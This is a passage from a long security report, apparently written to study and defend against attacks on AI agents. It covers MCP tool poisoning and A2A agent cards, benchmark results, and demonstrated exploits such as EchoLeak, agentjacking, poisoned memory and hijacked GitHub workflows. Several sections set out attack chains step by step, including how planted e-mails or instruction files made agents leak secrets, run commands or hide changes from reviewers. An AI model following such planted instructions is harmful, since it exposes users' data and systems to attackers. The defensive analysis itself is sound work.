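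The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. Most attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text, but in 18.9% of the failures the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count such a call as a failure because it isn't stealthy. It could be just as bad for the parcel firm, though, since the attacker's server would receive whatever the model put in the call.

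Attack texts written for tool results rarely worked in tool descriptions. When Wang and colleagues moved texts from an older benchmark into descriptions, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on a model that followed purpose-built malicious descriptions in 41.8% of cases. A bare command may be enough in a tool result because it arrives in the middle of a task, but a description arrives before the task and needs to specify when the command applies and why. A good score on AgentDojo, which plants its text in tool results, is therefore weak evidence that a model resists poisoned descriptions.

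Marking the planted text as important raised the average success rate across all models by 2 percentage points, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it cut the rate for changed inputs from 47.7% to 6.4%. Training may have made Claude less likely to follow text with that marker. If so, descriptions without it are more dangerous for Claude, much as false diagnoses worked better than open commands against the agents that read monitoring data.

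*MCPTox* stops once the model has written its tool calls. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has agents work through whole tasks on real servers, with up to 20 steps per task. It pairs each of 245 tasks with one of 20 types of attack and uses ordinary code to check whether the user's and the attacker's goals were met. Across 13 models, attacks succeeded in 29.8% to 48.2% of cases.

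These totals combine very different attacks. Descriptions that redirected the model to another tool succeeded in 70.6% of cases, but other kinds of poisoned description averaged 19.1%, well below the rates in *MCPTox*. Attacks on the host averaged 81.9%, and one of them, which forged a user's identity, succeeded every time on every model. That last result is weak evidence about the models, because an attacker who can rewrite messages inside the host already controls the software that identifies the user to the model, and the model has no other way to check.

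Zong and colleagues also tried adding a safety warning to each request. The overall attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The success rate fell by 21 percentage points for attempts to steal passwords and keys, but rose by 9 points for attacks through a tool with a name similar to a trusted one's. A warning seems to help a model notice actions that look dangerous, and choosing between two similar tools doesn't look dangerous.

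Other studies cover more of the protocol. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tested ten agents with 405 tools and 2,000 attacks of 12 types, including false error messages and tool results disguised as user messages. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) built working malicious servers for 12 categories of attack and found that existing scanners did not protect users well enough. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a client program with a known flaw that lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. That attack doesn't involve the model, so a firm that tests only how its model responds to planted text would miss it.

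### Are more capable models easier to attack?

*MCP Security Bench* and *MCPTox* both report that stronger models were more vulnerable, and both attribute this to the models' skill at following instructions. *MCPTox* has the cleanest comparison because it includes Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without extended reasoning.

| Qwen3 model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
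|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in every model. Model size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was the hardest to attack, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. To obey a poisoned description, a model has to remember a rule from a long list of tools, notice that the current request falls under it and make an extra or altered call. Some weak models may be safe only because they can't do this, which is the "security through incompetence" that Evtimov and colleagues saw in web agents.

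The evidence in *MCP-SafetyBench* is weaker. Across the 13 models, success at the user's tasks and resistance to attacks had a correlation of −0.57, so differences in task success account for roughly a third of the variation in resistance. The task scores are a poor measure of ability, because they come from runs under attack and the best was only 21.2%. Some models are also exceptions to the trend. GPT-5, for example, completed more tasks than GPT-4.1 (15.9%, against 9.8%), yet attacks on it succeeded less often (37.6%, against 42.5%). Reasoning models as a group were no more vulnerable than the others. That comparison doesn't refute the Qwen3 result, because the groups contained different models from different developers, while *MCPTox* switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

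All three benchmarks date from 2025, and the pattern of more capable models being more vulnerable may not hold for the models of 2026. For attacks in the text of tool results, it seems to have reversed. In the AgentDojo runs by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, while attacks often succeeded against the older and weaker GPT-4.1. Developers have evidently trained newer models against such attacks.

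That training may help less with tool descriptions. A developer can teach a model to distrust commands in a fetched web page, but a model has to follow tool descriptions to some extent to use the tools. In *MCPTox*, the poisoned description was also part of the system prompt, so a model that ranks its sources as Wallace and colleagues intended would have given it the highest authority. GPT-5.5's AgentDojo result doesn't show that the model would resist a poisoned holiday tool, so the parcel firm would have to test that with the tools it uses.

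### The revision of 28 July 2026

The revised protocol deals mainly with who may call a server. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. An authorisation server checks who the user is and gives the client a code. The client exchanges the code for a token, which it sends with each request.

An MCP client often deals with many servers, which exposes it to mix-up attacks, where an attacker who runs one authorisation server tricks the client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. According to Model Context Protocol's release post (2026), authorisation servers should now include their name in each response, and clients must check it before using the code. Clients must also keep each authorisation server's credentials separate and may not reuse them with another. In an earlier post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol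 (2026) expects a future version to require clients to reject responses without a name, so for now an authorisation server can leave it out.

These rules protect tokens but don't restrict what a server writes, so a malicious server can follow all of them and still send a poisoned description. Neither post mentions a requirement to show users a changed description. Servers now state how long a client may reuse a list of tools before requesting it again, which reduces traffic but doesn't show whether a new list contains something the user never approved.

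The revision also removed sessions. Previously, a server could give a client a session ID, which the client's software sent with every later request. Now each request is independent. To keep information between requests, a server returns a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model passes back in its next call. Model Context Protocol recommends handles because they are visible to the model, which can use them across tools.

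An attacker may be able to plant or read text that the model can see. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to the software at either end and its developers. Suppose the refund server gives each open claim a handle, and a customer's e-mail contains the handle of someone else's claim. The assistant may pass that handle to the server as though it belonged to this customer. The handle is a valid credential, as Kale calls it, only if the server accepts it without further proof. A server that checks on every request whether the handle belongs to the user will refuse it.

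The check is harder at the parcel firm, where the assistant probably uses one account with the payment company for all the firm's customers. If so, every request reaches the server under the same user, and the firm's own code has to compare the handle with the logged-in customer.

The revision lets servers supply small web pages for the host to display inside the AI application. Kale warns that an attacker could store a script in one of these pages that would run when someone viewed it. The host displays each page in an isolated frame and can review its template in advance. Actions that start in the page need the same consent as a direct tool call. The revision also deprecates sampling, which lets a server send prompts to the host's model, but sampling will keep working for at least a year.

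Every request also has to name its tool in a header, which a gateway at the edge of the firm's network can read easily. The gateway could block refund calls at night, for instance, but it can't distinguish a refund call prompted by a customer's honest complaint from one prompted by a sentence in another tool's description.

### Addresses that an agent passes to a server

The values in a tool call can also harm the server that receives them. Some servers fetch whatever web address the agent gives them. An attacker who steers the agent can make such a server contact a machine on its owner's network that is closed to outsiders. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

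Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations with no shared code repaired this fault after the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin told them about it. The fault in Google's server, which connects agents to databases, had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one of which checked addresses against a list of permitted sites while the other fetched any address it received.

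The remedy is ordinary network security. In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) recommends that servers treat every value in a tool call as untrusted, and that they check where an address leads when they connect and again after any redirect. The document is an individual's draft for the internet standards body IETF, not a standard, and is set to expire on 3 December 2026. Part of it is already out of date, because it requires servers to refuse calls until an opening handshake is complete, and the July revision of MCP removed that handshake.

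### Agent cards and tasks in A2A

IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* describes an A2A exchange as starting with discovery, in which a client agent looks for a remote agent suited to the task. The client reads agent cards, which organisations usually publish at a standard location on their websites. According to Gurple, an attacker can poison a card's name and description, as well as the name, description and examples of each skill it lists.

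These agent card fields matter little if ordinary code picks the partner's agent from a fixed list, but if a model reads several cards and chooses between them, the fields enter its context in much the same way as tool descriptions. A card can then do damage even without a hidden command. For example, a dishonest courier could claim to handle every kind of parcel in every country and so attract tasks, along with the customers' addresses that come with them.

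Once the client has chosen a remote agent, it sends a message, and the remote agent can open a task with its own identifier. The task moves from submitted to working and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The remote agent may pause it to ask for more information or authorisation. Each stage carries text from one organisation's agent to the other's.

| Stage | Text that crosses over | Agent that reads it |
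|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The card's description, skills and examples | The parcel firm's |
| Request | The task message and attached data | The partner's |
| Pause | A question or a demand for authorisation | The parcel firm's |
| Result | Status messages and finished documents | The parcel firm's |

Either side can attack the other. A malicious card or result reaches the client, while a malicious task reaches the remote agent.

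The pauses need particular care because they turn one request into a conversation. The partner's agent might ask for the customer's postcode, which it needs, then for a phone number, which a driver might need, and then for the customer's other recent orders. A check applied to each question separately may allow all three. The firm can avoid this by deciding beforehand which fields a delivery query may disclose and enforcing that list in ordinary code.

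Few benchmarks test messages between agents. In the clearest experiment described so far, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, planted text passed through three agents even though each separated instructions from data correctly. The experiment used a laboratory system, so it doesn't show how often this happens between companies that use A2A.

### From one protocol to the other

Many systems use both protocols, and a planted instruction may be trusted more as it passes from one to the other. Syed describes a chain of this kind, called "protocol pivoting". An agent reads a planted instruction, for example in a web page, and makes an MCP call to an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request because it comes from a peer agent. The second agent may interact with an outside service on the first agent's behalf.

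*Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, describes three attack scenarios. In the first, the attack starts in MCP and reaches A2A. In the second, the attacker impersonates an agent and the attack moves from A2A to MCP. In the third, context from either protocol influences behaviour in the other. The paper attributes the problem to the protocols' separate origins, since each one's security model is based on the assumption that the protocol operates alone.

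In October, Syed presented the repairs at Google, JPMorgan and the other three organisations as confirmation that the fault was structural. The repairs support the claim that unrelated teams make the same mistake when they build MCP servers. But the repaired fault lies within a single server, so the repairs don't show that an instruction travelled from MCP through A2A to a second agent in any of these organisations. Press coverage confused the flaw in individual servers with an attack that spreads between agents. The Russian headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, says that AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands, but the article describes request-forgery and query-injection flaws alongside Syed's scenarios.

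The scenarios are still plausible because each step is known to work in some setting. An attacker can plant text in what an agent reads, that text can lead the agent to misuse tools, and a second agent can treat the first agent's summary as an instruction. How often the whole chain would succeed is unknown. If each of the three steps worked half the time, independently of the others, the chain would work one time in eight.

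Antipov advises treating messages from other agents as untrusted and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. At the parcel firm, the payments agent would then check a refund request from the assistant as strictly as one from a customer.

### What a signature proves

An agent card can carry a digital signature. The publisher computes it from the card's contents with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this card and that nobody has altered it since.

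A signature on an agent card doesn't prove that the card is true, since a courier can sign a card that overstates its skills. The firm also has to know whose key made the signature. An attacker who registers a web domain that closely resembles the partner's can publish a card there with a valid signature, made with the attacker's own key. The firm should therefore get the partner's public key through a channel it already trusts, such as the contract between the two companies.

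The signature on a card doesn't cover the messages that follow. Authentication covers those, for example with a token that the partner's agent sends with each request, and stops a stranger from posing as the partner. But it doesn't show where the partner's agent got the content of a message. If the agent copied a false delivery notice from a web page, the firm would still receive it from the real partner, over an encrypted connection and with a valid token.

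Knowing the sender still lets the firm limit what each partner's messages can trigger, record who sent what, and cut off a partner whose agent misbehaves. For a lost parcel, the firm might open a claim based on the partner's report but release the money only after a clerk or its own records confirm the loss.

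## Demonstrated attacks on deployed assistants

Laboratory tests measure how often a model follows planted text, but a finished product also has filters, permissions and approval dialogs around the model. A researcher's demonstration shows one way to get past all of them. Researchers usually report the attack to the vendor first and publish the steps after a fix.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their e-mails, files and chats. Outsiders can't query Copilot, but it can read e-mails they send to employees. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at the firm Aim Security extracted confidential data with one e-mail.

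1. The attacker sends an e-mail of plain text. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through, because the instructions seem to address the employee and never mention an AI.
2. The e-mail sits in the mailbox. The employee doesn't have to open it.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, such as the rules on leave. Copilot searches the mailbox and retrieves part of the attacker's e-mail.
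4. The model receives this text together with internal material. It follows the instruction to pick the most sensitive item in its context and writes that item into the web address of an image in its answer.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, and the request carries the secret to the attacker's server.

The attack depends on Copilot retrieving the e-mail, and the researchers did not know how Copilot's retriever worked. They assumed it might compare vectors, so they wrote one long e-mail in sections. Each section had a heading on a different subject and repeated the instructions, which gave the e-mail many chances to match a question. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

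Two safeguards failed to stop the data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in another valid format. The Copilot page also allowed browsers to load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so the browser contacted Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint and worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

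Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match the steps to standard categories of weakness. The table simplifies their result.

| Link in the chain | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|
| The injection filter passes the e-mail | Specific to AI: the instructions look like business correspondence |
| Copilot puts a stranger's e-mail beside internal files | Ordinary: weak access control |
| The model obeys the e-mail | Specific to AI: prompt injection |
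| The link filter misses one way of writing a link | Ordinary: incomplete checking of output |
| The Teams service fetches any address | Ordinary: server-side request forgery |

A better link filter would have blocked this path even if the model had followed the e-mail's instructions. The parcel firm could likewise use ordinary code to strip external images and links from its assistant's answers.

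Aim reported the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft repaired its servers in May, a month before the details became public. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), that was Microsoft's own score, and the US vulnerability database gave the flaw 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but somebody still has to ask Copilot a question.

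The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an e-mail instructed the agent to find sensitive e-mails and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it.

### Browser assistants

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four studies from July. One, by the firm Manifold Security, is about Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act in the user's accounts.

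Claude for Chrome offers nine fixed tasks, such as reading Gmail, and starts one when the user clicks on the claude.ai website. Another extension can forge that click to start a task the user never requested, using Claude's access to the user's mail, documents and calendar. The attacker only chooses among Anthropic's own tasks and supplies no text, so a filter for planted instructions would find nothing. Browsers already mark clicks that come from a script, as TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) explains, but Claude for Chrome did not check for the mark.

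To carry out this attack, a rogue extension must already be able to run a script on claude.ai (The Hacker News, 2026). The Next Web writes, less precisely, that any installed extension can do it. By default, the user also has to approve the forged task. Manifold therefore scored the flaw at 7.7, rising to 9.6 if the user has let Claude act without asking.

Anthropic had restricted outside callers to the nine tasks in May, after an earlier report. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that this limited what another extension could request but didn't check who was requesting it. The forged click still worked in version 1.0.80 on 7 July. According to OffSeq (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the report and was tracking it as part of a broader issue.

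In August, the firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on Claude's Chrome extension that used planted text. Notebookcheck reports that the attack needed only one e-mail and a request to summarise the inbox. Claude sent out the Gmail contents and shared the victim's whole Google Drive, and the attacker took over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Zenity also attacked four other browser assistants, and Callahan, on the news site Forkast, reports that some vendors declined to issue a fix.

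### Poisoned memory

Another July study, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a stranger's e-mail can give a personal agent a lasting false memory. The study assumes that the attacker can send only one e-mail and never sees the agent's reply. For the attack to succeed, the agent has to save the false memory, say nothing revealing to its owner, and act on the memory in a later session.

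To write such e-mails, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model against their own copy of a typical agent. They then tested the e-mails on real agent software connected to a working mail server. In 56 test cases, the whole attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit with Sonnet 4.6. The attack uses the agent's permission to edit its own memory. There was no single fault for a vendor to repair, and the attack remained effective against the defences they tried.

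The test assumed that owners don't watch the agent's tool calls or read its memory files. That seems a fair assumption for most people, although OpenClaw keeps its memory in readable text files. The Next Web also describes a trial with a Google mailbox, apparently from the same paper. The e-mails passed the normal spam filters, and the agent saved the planted instructions in more than half of cases.

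Vendors have closed some other ways to attack assistants through their memory. After Cisco poisoned the memory of the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic changed the agent's system prompt in version 2.1.50. Ayush Paul's "Memory Heist", published in July, instead took information out of memory. Willison (2026) explains that Claude couldn't add a secret to an address of its own, because it could open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a page it had opened linked to. Paul built a fake coffee-shop website whose links let Claude spell out the user's name, employer and home town, one letter per link. According to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, Anthropic responded by stopping Claude from following links on outside pages.

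### A poisoned model and changing connectors

The other two studies in The Next Web's group did not attack a live assistant, despite the headline. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model themselves, in about an hour and for less than £75. Ten training examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole, even in response to new requests. Such an attack would enter through the supply chain and rely on developers trusting the model enough to download it and use its code. No patch can repair a copy already in use, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have downloaded the model.

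The security firm PromptArmor measured how often connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, change after users have approved them. Over six weeks, 931 of 2,517 connectors changed, and their operators rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. At that rate, a firm with ten connectors would have to review four or five rewritten descriptions in six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data. No change is known to have been malicious, but frequent changes make a malicious one harder to notice.

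### Agentjacking and the channel it used

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes an attack on developers who use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. A website that uses Sentry contains a key that lets visitors' browsers send reports but not read them. The key is public by design, so an attacker can copy it and send a false report formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error.

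*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that uses an error report in Sentry containing a malicious command. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent queries Sentry through MCP, receives the report and runs the command with the developer's full privileges. The command could then steal passwords or private source code. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack.

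The content therefore entered through Sentry's public reporting interface and reached the model as an MCP tool result. The MCP server was legitimate and its tool descriptions were unaltered, so a check for changed descriptions would have found nothing. The attack closely resembles that of Pasquini and colleagues, who planted false diagnoses in monitoring data, but it targeted Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, which developers use every day.

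Tenet reports a success rate of 85% and says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing. The testing was unusually broad for a demonstration, covering organisations from large corporations to independent developers. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. An attacker could write a report to any of them, but some may have no agent that reads it.

*AgentJacking* (2026) reports that Sentry declined to fix the root cause and called it "technically not defensible". That position is reasonable, because a service that accepts error reports from any visitor's browser can't easily tell a real crash from an invented one. But the check can happen later. The agent could ask for approval before running a command from a report, or software could remove the report's free text first, as in Pasquini's defence.

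### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents read an instruction file when they start in a folder and treat it as the developer's rules for the project. Codex and Cursor use AGENTS.md. Since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a Claude-specific instruction file, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

On 22 October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install function-color, a known malicious package. The report combines an incident with a demonstration, and *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) separates the two.

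| | On the customer's machine | In Forever's tests |
|---|---|---|
| How the file arrived | Nobody knows | A web page saved it without asking |
| What the agent did | Tried to install the package | Codex downloaded and ran it |
| Outcome | Forever's software blocked the installation | The attacker's code ran on an isolated virtual machine |

*An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts once it had started in a folder containing the malicious file. The chance that a visit to a malicious website leads to an infection also depends on where the visitor starts the agent. Forever reproduced the attack on Claude Code as well. In both products, the agent runs with the user's permissions, rewrites its own settings, and can then install malware or hand over its login token.

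Forever's executive summary describes a website planting the file and says the firm caught this on a real machine. The customer's case doesn't support that, since the file's origin is unknown. The summary also says that half of the companies measured had employees running these assistants, but the technical part makes the much more alarming claim that about half of customers run an agent inside Downloads. As KIberblick notes, Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and nobody has independently checked its figures.

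Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents did what their designers intended. Users can protect themselves by starting agents only in project folders. But operating systems already ask for confirmation before running a program from the internet, and an agent could do the same before following an instruction file saved by a browser.

A web page can also make an agent change its own settings. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) summarises a July report on Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Hidden text on a page made Kiro edit its list of MCP servers and start the attacker's server with the developer's privileges. Amazon fixed this in version 0.11.130.

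### Custom GPTs

Each of these demonstrations began with a researcher looking for an attack path that worked. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) is more systematic and tests a set of attacks against many custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions, files and tools added by their builders. It distinguishes three kinds of attacker by where they can write: in the chat, in outside content that the GPT's tools fetch, or in the GPT's knowledge files.

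Attacks on the most popular GPTs extracted the hidden instructions with an overall success rate of more than 80%, and custom tools and knowledge files with a rate of 100%. The researchers also cite a larger study of 10,000 GPTs, which found nearly 90% of system prompts exposed. A leaked knowledge file would be harmless if it contained a public price list, but serious if it contained customer records.

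They then used all three routes to try to make GPTs misuse their tools. An attack counted as a success only if the GPT called the right tool and carried out the malicious operation, so merely repeating the attacker's words did not count.

To test defences, Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs from the leaked instructions, added protective wording and repeated the attacks. The wording helped, but they tested it only against the same attacks.

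### What a working path proves

A single success proves that an attack path exists, but it does not show how often the attack works, because researchers can adjust an attack until it succeeds and rarely publish the failures. It also does not show whether criminals use the path, which has to be established from incident reports. A lack of known victims is only weak reassurance when the theft may leave no trace on the victim's computer, as with ShadowLeak.

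Closing one attack path may also leave a similar one open. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension could run commands on a user's computer through Dispatch, a feature that passes tasks to Claude's desktop program. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the computer.

Vendors often object that an attack requires the user to do something first. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* reported that opening Claude Code on a malicious project was enough to run the attacker's commands. Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed", because a user who trusts a folder also trusts its configuration. Yet Anthropic had worked with Check Point on similar flaws, published in February in *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), so the line between a flaw and a user's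 mistake is evidently not fixed.

In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a compromised software package writes the agent's instruction file. According to daily.dev's piece of the same title, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised package. This is largely right about privileges, because such a package can already run code. But NVIDIA's planted file also included an instruction to leave the agent's change out of the summary, so a busy reviewer who reads only the summary would miss it.

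An agent's settings can also expose it to attack. The AI Now Institute got coding agents to run an attacker's code while the agents were checking a software library for security holes. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, the agents were running in modes that let them approve their own commands. A firm can avoid those modes, but someone then has to read the agents' requests, and Zenity's attack shows that requiring approval doesn't always help.

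The objection about user actions is strongest when the action is unusual, such as installing a rogue extension. It is much weaker for EchoLeak, agentjacking and Zenity's attack, where the victim only asked a question, requested a bug fix or wanted an inbox summary, which are the kinds of tasks people buy these assistants for.

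## Demonstrated attacks on pipelines started by events

When an e-mail reaches the parcel firm's support mailbox, software starts the assistant without a request from anyone. The victims of EchoLeak and agentjacking, by contrast, had asked their assistants for something.

### From an event to a model call

Engineers call this event-driven processing. At the parcel firm it has five steps.

1. A customer sends an e-mail. The mail server, which is the producer here, stores the e-mail and publishes an event, a short record that message 4817 has arrived.
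2. The event waits in a queue, so that a burst of mail doesn't overload the assistant. In other systems, the event announces a new file in a storage bucket, which is a folder in the cloud.
3. A handler, a small program that runs whenever the queue holds an event, fetches the e-mail and looks up the sender's past parcels.
4. The handler builds the context and calls the model, which may call the refund tool.
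5. The handler confirms that it has finished, and the queue deletes the event.

A customer using the chat window can log in first, which lets the firm restrict the conversation to that customer's parcels. The mailbox handler, however, starts before anyone has verified who sent the e-mail. It runs under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and needs access to the records of every customer who might write. The payment company's log will record only that the service account paid a refund, so an investigator may be unable to tell which e-mail caused the payment unless the handler attaches the event's number to each tool call.

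Many queues deliver an event again if the handler doesn't confirm it in time. If the handler crashes between steps 4 and 5, the assistant processes the same e-mail twice and may pay twice. This can happen by accident, but an attacker who finds a message that reliably crashes the handler after the payment could use it to trigger repeated payments. The refund tool should therefore refuse a second payment for the same event.

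### Content, timing and volume

Whoever writes the content of an event doesn't always decide when the processing starts or how often.

| Event | Who controls the content | Who controls timing and volume |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail to the support mailbox | Any sender | Any sender |
| Web form that accepts only a parcel number | Any visitor, but only the number | Any visitor |
| Nightly copy of a carrier's notice | The carrier, and anyone who can post on the page | The parcel firm |
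| Bug report that a developer assigns to an agent | Whoever wrote the report | The developer |

An attacker can do damage just by controlling the number of e-mails sent. If the firm pays 5 cents in model fees for each e-mail, 200,000 e-mails sent overnight cost it $10,000, even if the assistant correctly rejects every one. Dehghantanha's survey calls this kind of attack "Denial of Cash". A single e-mail could also be enough if it comes from an address that answers automatically, because the assistant and the other program could keep replying to each other, and each message is a new event.

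In the last row of the table, a trusted person has to start the agent. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes how this protection failed on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. An attacker could open a harmless issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, and wait for a maintainer to assign it to the Copilot coding agent. The attacker would then immediately change the text, so the agent read a version the maintainer had not approved.

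GitHub's fix of 22 May 2025 blocked a later step, in which the attacker started another automatic process by proposing a change to the agent's work. The general remedy for the first step is to give the agent a saved copy of the text the person approved.

### Issues that start a coding agent

GitHub Actions runs a workflow, a list of steps in a file, whenever a chosen event occurs in a code repository. Developers use workflows to test and publish software, so the machines that run them often hold access tokens. Some projects have added an agent that sorts new issues, which strangers can usually open on a public repository.

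*PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes the resulting weakness, which the security firm Aikido found in workflows built on several companies' agents. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered the finding in December 2025. In 2026, *GitLost* (Levi) described an attack on GitHub's new Agentic Workflows, and *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described one on the workflow that labelled issues for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

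| Workflow | Trigger, and who could cause it | What the agent could reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini CLI | An issue, which a stranger could open | Keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, and a token to read and change issues and code proposals | Google repaired it within four days |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Assignment of an issue that a stranger could open | The organisation's private repositories, and public comments | No code fix reported in July 2026 |
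| OpenAI's Codex repository | A new issue from any user | A command line in a restricted environment | OpenAI removed the agent |

In the Gemini case, Google's developers had passed the issue's text to the workflow in a way that prevented it from running as a command, but the model still received the text in its prompt. The agent had only a few tools, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Being able to edit issues was enough to leak data. Following planted instructions, the agent wrote its secret keys into the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository were public.

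Aikido ran this test on a private copy with test credentials, so it shows that Google's configuration was vulnerable but not that anyone stole Google's keys. Daelman reports the same pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies, though Aikido had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub Actions are safer by default because they run only when the person who triggers them already has permission to change the repository's code. A developer can turn this check off with one setting. With the check off, Aikido could almost always get Claude Code to leak a powerful token. The attack worked even when the workflow left the issue's text out of the prompt, because Claude fetched the text with its own tools.

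The agent in the GitLost case had all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining. It read a stranger's text, had access to private repositories and could post in public. In Levi's test, an automatic process assigned the issue, which started the agent, and the agent published a file from a private repository as a comment. Requiring an assignment gave no protection because no person made it. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed use by criminals as of September. An organisation can still protect itself by denying access to private repositories to any workflow that strangers can start.

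The claims about Codex need more caution. Worty and Madder, who work for the security firm Depi, write that they gained control over the process that publishes OpenAI's official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, separates what they demonstrated from what they inferred. In their own test environment, Worty and Madder made the agent run commands and extracted GitHub tokens. They did not publish a malicious version, and they tested the decisive step with looser restrictions than those in OpenAI's public configuration. In June, GitHub had also begun to limit what workflows started by untrusted events could store for later workflows, which may have blocked another step. The first step is well supported and serious on its own, since any user could send text to an agent with command-line access.

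OpenAI fixed this by replacing the agent with a plain model call that has no tools for running commands. This suits the task well because the model only has to return a word to suggest a label. A planted instruction can still get an issue mislabelled, but it can't make the model run commands.

Criminals already use the same triggers, though without involving a model. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, reports that the security firm Radware found at least 83 malicious posts to 61 public repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September. The posts contained hidden commands that work only if a workflow pastes the text directly into a command line, and Radware found evidence that they ran in two cases. The campaign provides little evidence of how agents would have responded, but it shows that one attacker can set off workflows in dozens of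 projects in under an hour, which would leave maintainers little time to step in.

### Web forms

A web form can start an agent immediately, or it can store text that an agent reads later. Only the first case is an event-driven attack, though news reports often describe both as attacks through a form.

ForcedLeak, the best-known case, belongs to the second kind. It targeted Agentforce, which companies use to build agents on top of their Salesforce customer records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that the attack used Web-to-Lead, a public form where people such as conference visitors leave their details. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions in the form, and Salesforce stored them as a sales lead. The agent read them only when an employee later asked it about that lead. It had access to customer data, which could leave through an expired web domain.

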